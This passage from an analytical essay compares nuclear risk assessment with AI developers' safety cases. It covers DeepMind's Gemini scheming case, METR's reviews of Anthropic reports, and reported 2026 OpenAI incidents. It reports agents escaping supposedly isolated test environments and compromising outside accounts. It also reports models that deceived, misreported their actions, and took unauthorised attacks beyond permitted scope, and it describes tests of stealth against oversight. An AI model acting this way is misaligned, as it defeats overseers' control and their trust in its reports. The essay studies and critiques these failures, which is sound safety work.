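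Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They agree in their discussion that the biggest drawback for now is probably that the models are static. Nuclear PRA offers little help here because it usually excludes sabotage, so analysts don't have to predict what an intelligent opponent will do.

A critic in the same discussion argues that experts should instead see everything known about a new AI model and estimate directly how much damage it will do. They could then allow for attackers' and defenders' responses, which the chain of steps leaves out. The researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. The critic answers that experts can agree on narrow questions but still disagree about the risk model that combines the answers. The researchers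 have not yet compared the two methods, but hope to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

The critic probably has the better argument about accuracy, at least while the models omit such large effects. But the detailed model is easier to update. If ransom payments fall by half, an analyst can change one number and see the effect, whereas a direct estimate doesn't show which part to revise.

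SaferAI also cites the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as a precedent. The study drew intense criticism, and the NRC partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it made its assumptions visible, so others could correct them, and it found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators had worried about. The accident at Three Mile Island later developed from such minor events. This history is a good reason to publish rough AI risk models for criticism, but not to rely on their total risk estimates yet.

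### What carries over without good probabilities

Much of PRA configuration control is knowing what has changed and who must respond. A company could apply these practices to the invented coding assistant even if it trusted none of the numbers.

| Practice | At a nuclear plant | For the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Analysts record changes that may affect the PRA, including those waiting for the next release | The company records new tools, limits and supplier updates, with the risk pathways each might open |
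| Model of record | Staff base decisions on one approved version | Staff use one approved risk analysis, with its tests and assumptions |
| Named owner | A PRA engineer reviews relevant modifications | One person receives every change notice and can delay a release |
| Temporary configurations | Planners assess risk before taking equipment out of service | Staff need approval before they switch off a safeguard or widen access |
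| Recheck of past decisions | Analysts review decisions that relied on the old PRA | The owner reopens approvals that relied on old test results |

The rule for temporary configurations does not have to rely on probabilities. When a reactor is shut down, American plants usually just check five essential functions. The company could similarly list four protections: the filter, the isolated sandbox, an engineer's approval before code reaches a live system, and a backup of every file. Staff could switch off one for up to a day if they gave a reason, but would need a senior manager's approval to switch off two at once. This would catch the most dangerous combinations, although without reliable numbers nobody could show that a day was short enough.

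The published misuse models could not be used to answer that question, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Switching off the filter therefore changes nothing in their calculation. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If that chance were 0.2 with the filter on and 1 with it off, the risk added by the AI would be five times as high while the filter was off.

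Rechecking past decisions requires even less arithmetic. Suppose the company connected the assistant's sandbox to an internal server in March, partly because the model was poor at breaking into computers. In June the supplier releases a model that solves much harder BountyBench tasks. The owner can find the March approval in the log and reopen it knowing only that the new model is better at breaking in, without having to trust the estimate that the expected loss has risen from $113 million to $130 million.

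## Have AI developers kept their safety arguments current?

AI developers have kept their safety arguments only partly current, as far as the public record shows. They rerun tests on new models and sometimes withhold a release when the results are bad. But they have published few complete safety arguments, and in at least two cases a newer model arrived before outside reviewers finished their work. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of test environments that should have contained them, so some of the company's assumptions about those environments were wrong.

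### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm when used inside the company, even if it had such goals.

They argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use facts about its own setting) and a highly skilled human's stealth in getting around oversight. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both, and lacking either one would be enough for the claim to hold.

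Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of these tests. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent that can work faster by breaking rules, but loses points if an occasional check catches it. In one awareness test, a setting limits the length of the model's answers, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

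Six outside reviewers examined the safety case and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, then modelled the system, looked for routes to severe harm, checked each step of the argument for reasons it might not hold, and built three counter-arguments. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which explained the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft of their paper. They saw no internal safety documents.

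The reviewers could not tell which system the safety case covered, because "AI model" might have meant the trained model alone or the model with its scaffold, memory, tools and safeguards. They wrote their own description of the system, with eleven components, and concluded that the tests had included only one, the language model.

This gap is serious because the other components can supply abilities the model lacks. A memory that lasts between sessions could gradually collect details about the company's computers, and a scaffold could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. If Google DeepMind added such a memory, the safety case could become false even though the model's weights and test scores stayed the same.

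It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on software with billions of users.

The reviewers also challenged the assumption that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither case required stealth. The Knight Capital example is weak because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example is much stronger because estimated losses in Britain alone were $2 billion or more.

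### Four months without a trigger

Google DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was not based on measurable criteria. A successor might gain new tools in the first week, and the safety case would not require another review. The reviewers wanted re-evaluation to be triggered by events such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. They also wanted a process for using operating data to update the risk assessment.

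The concern is greater than for a nuclear plant, whose owner does not try to make the pumps less reliable between PRA updates. The AI developer was working to improve some of the abilities that the safety case said the model lacked, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is a better product.

Google DeepMind had already listed many of the doubts, including that the tests might be too hard or too specific and that better scaffolds might raise the scores. It may also have intended the safety case as research. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used it to decide on a release, but they judged it by the standard for such a decision. They praised its clear structure and the company's choice to publish the tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. The review is therefore better evidence that AI safety cases fall short of practice in older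 industries than that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### Later Gemini models

In November 2025, six months after publishing the safety case, Google DeepMind reported results from the same kind of tests on Gemini 3 Pro. The original four months had presumably run out by then. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Its scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, but notably higher on two awareness challenges and much lower on one stealth challenge. The report mentions five stealth tests in one passage and four elsewhere, without explanation.

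Google DeepMind thus updated the evidence but not the full argument. It summarised the reasoning from 2025 and referred readers to the earlier paper, but did not define the system more precisely or set a new expiry date. It called the approach exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

Yet the company relied on this reasoning, written for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to reach an important conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the newer model was substantially inclined to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. The company still considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

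The tests also used "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro rather than the released version. Google DeepMind expected similar results from both because general capability tests had shown no material difference between them. As a precaution, it ran some extra tests on the final version for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it described none for stealth and awareness. General capability scores are indirect evidence about such specific abilities, though the two versions may well perform similarly.

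One of the reviewers' complaints about the 2025 safety case was that it lacked proof that the model had not deliberately done badly to appear less dangerous. Google DeepMind did check Gemini 3 Pro for this behavior and found no examples, although the model sometimes indicated that it knew it was in an artificial environment.

The next version received less public documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, calls the model the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. That fits what a Google spokesperson told Fortune in 2025, that the company would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Bankson, an AI governance expert, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions. He had good reason to worry, because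 in the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened some models' refusals.

A new version of the scheming safety case may not appear for some time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for "periodic" risk assessments, with no stated interval, for a model with enough stealth and awareness to undermine human control. The company requires a safety case only when a model reaches a higher, critical level, such as the ability to automate the work of a team of AI researchers. It says safety cases "may be updated" after release in response to incidents and other monitoring.

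The framework settles one of the reviewers' questions for the future by defining an internal deployment as a release to Google employees, not just to Google DeepMind employees.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic gave its outside reviewer, METR, much better access. Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material. Anthropic also claimed that its conclusion would apply to future models within a specified scope. This is a reasonable way to avoid writing a new report for every small update, but someone has to check that each new model falls within the scope.

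Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 changed while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February and another that it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. Because METR tied each review to a dated version, readers can tell which text it judged.

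METR was much more critical of another Anthropic document, the Risk Report of February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

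Suppose ten people answer a survey and none thinks the model could replace a researcher. By the formula for clean tests in an earlier section, up to 26 per cent of all staff might still think it could, with 95 per cent confidence. If one answer was missing and there were really only nine, the limit rises to just 28 per cent. Such a miscount would be a reason to check Anthropic's other figures, but the small sample would weaken the conclusion far more.

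METR had a deeper objection, which better survey data would not resolve. Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation, but AI could speed up AI research substantially before it replaced the researchers, and that speedup could also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, though it said it would probably have disagreed from the report alone. By May there was more evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This evidence made the argument stronger over time, whereas a PRA usually becomes weaker. However, Anthropic could not have known about the later evidence in February, and that evidence supported only the claim about models already in use.

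METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, and wrote a second review that allowed for the expected changes. Those changes did not resolve METR's main objections. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR still criticises the survey and the report's neglect of faster research before full automation. It also points out that the report covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had when METR published its findings.

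By November, when METR reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's August report, the main dispute was whether the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

| Safety argument | Version reviewed | Review published | What the reviewers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming, Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | April 2026 | Public documents and a few clarifications |
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Summer 2025 | October 2025 | Unredacted drafts and other material |
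| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | February and March 2026 | March 2026 | An unredacted report and other material |
| Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2026 | The report and non-public material |

When the Gemini review came out, Google DeepMind had already released two newer models, even though the review took only three months. If a developer replaces its best model every three months, a three-month review that starts at a model's release will come out just as that model is replaced.

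Better access may shorten the work. METR published its first Opus 4.6 review about a month after the date of the report. The Gemini reviewers had to reconstruct the system description and the routes to harm on their own. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents.

### Test environments that were not isolated

A safety argument can also be out of date about where the model runs. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent in an environment that was meant to be offline but had a route to the internet, which the agent used to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable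 models until it had taken further precautions.

A larger failure had occurred in July. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test, compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had therefore been wrong to assume that the agents could not reach the outside world or one another.

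The eight nuclear site visits revealed similar mismatches, such as a PRA that modeled one added diesel generator as sufficient when the automatic controller needed two. Unlike a generator, an agent trying to finish a task may attempt many different actions and find a connection that an engineer missed. Inspecting the configuration file therefore provides only weak evidence that the agent is isolated. Testers also have to try to break out of the environment, and repeat the test after each change to the network.

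These incidents are directly relevant to the coding assistant's repaired safety case, which relies on the claim that the assistant cannot reach anything worth attacking. If the sandbox had an unknown connection, that claim would be false from the start, and the safety case would have no argument left against a serious attack.

A leaky environment also casts doubt on the test results. If agents can get help from outside, a good score may not reflect their own ability. If they can talk to one another, the 1,200 runs are not independent, because one agent's discovery may change what hundreds of others do. An analyst who used the 3/n rule on such results could be far too confident.

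OpenAI's monitoring worked in September, but people responded slowly. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would take about 900 in two and a half hours, which is a strong argument for the automatic shutdown described earlier.

The two incidents show that an important assumption can be wrong even at a leading developer. They don't establish how often this happens, because OpenAI has run many tests and the public does not know how many had a similar fault.

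### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the same month, re-evaluation led OpenAI to stop a change before it reached users. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and Codex, but on 28 September it said that it had shelved the release because internal tests showed problems with safety and alignment. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking for further instructions.

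The new model was better in other ways. It was more capable at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing, so a comparison based only on completed tasks would have favoured the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within permitted limits. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but sometimes the obstacle is a restriction it should respect.

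The choice of behaviour test matters too. AISI tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway.

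In OpenAI's own test, described earlier, Astra stayed within its limits better than Sol. Both results can be right because the tasks differed. AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the models' awareness of being in a simulation might have affected the results. Neither test alone shows whether Astra generally stays within its limits better than Sol. If the invented company's supplier replaced Sol with Astra, the company would need to test the assistant on its own tasks.

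The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to act on a bad result at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence of a well-maintained safety case, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and announced the outcome, and Jain's public explanation gave no pass mark or scores that an outsider could check. She also said that the company sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users, so the decision doesn't settle what its own staff may do with GPT-6.1 Astra.

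OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends. A later product built on that model might inherit the same fault, so its safety case should include new tests as well as a repeat of those that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

### Successes and failures that nobody sees

Routine successes rarely become public. A developer that retests a model after an update has little to announce if it finds nothing wrong, or if it finds a small problem and fixes it before release. People heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned a launch and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the reversal. Anthropic's pause in November, described earlier, was equally public.

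Some failures also go undetected. OpenAI learned of the September connection because an agent used it and monitoring detected the use. An unused connection in another environment could remain in place for months without being noticed. The known incidents may therefore make developers' average performance look worse than it is, while leaving out some of the worst mistakes.

Published criticism also falls mainly on the companies that publish the most. Outsiders could examine the Gemini safety case in detail only because Google DeepMind had released it, and a developer that publishes no argument avoids this kind of review. Ranking developers by their number of known faults might therefore favour the most secretive one. The Gemini reviewers recognised that their criticism might discourage companies from sharing safety cases.

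METR's access comes closest to that of the NRC staff who visited the eight nuclear plants, but METR reviewed written arguments, while the NRC staff could compare each working plant's PRA with its change records and maintenance logs. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for an AI developer that lists every change since the last safety case and gives the reason for each decision not to reassess.

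A developer could allow such a check without publishing its secrets. The Gemini reviewers recommend that companies name the exact version and setting a safety case covers, and state which changes would invalidate it. If evidence must stay confidential, they want the company to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.
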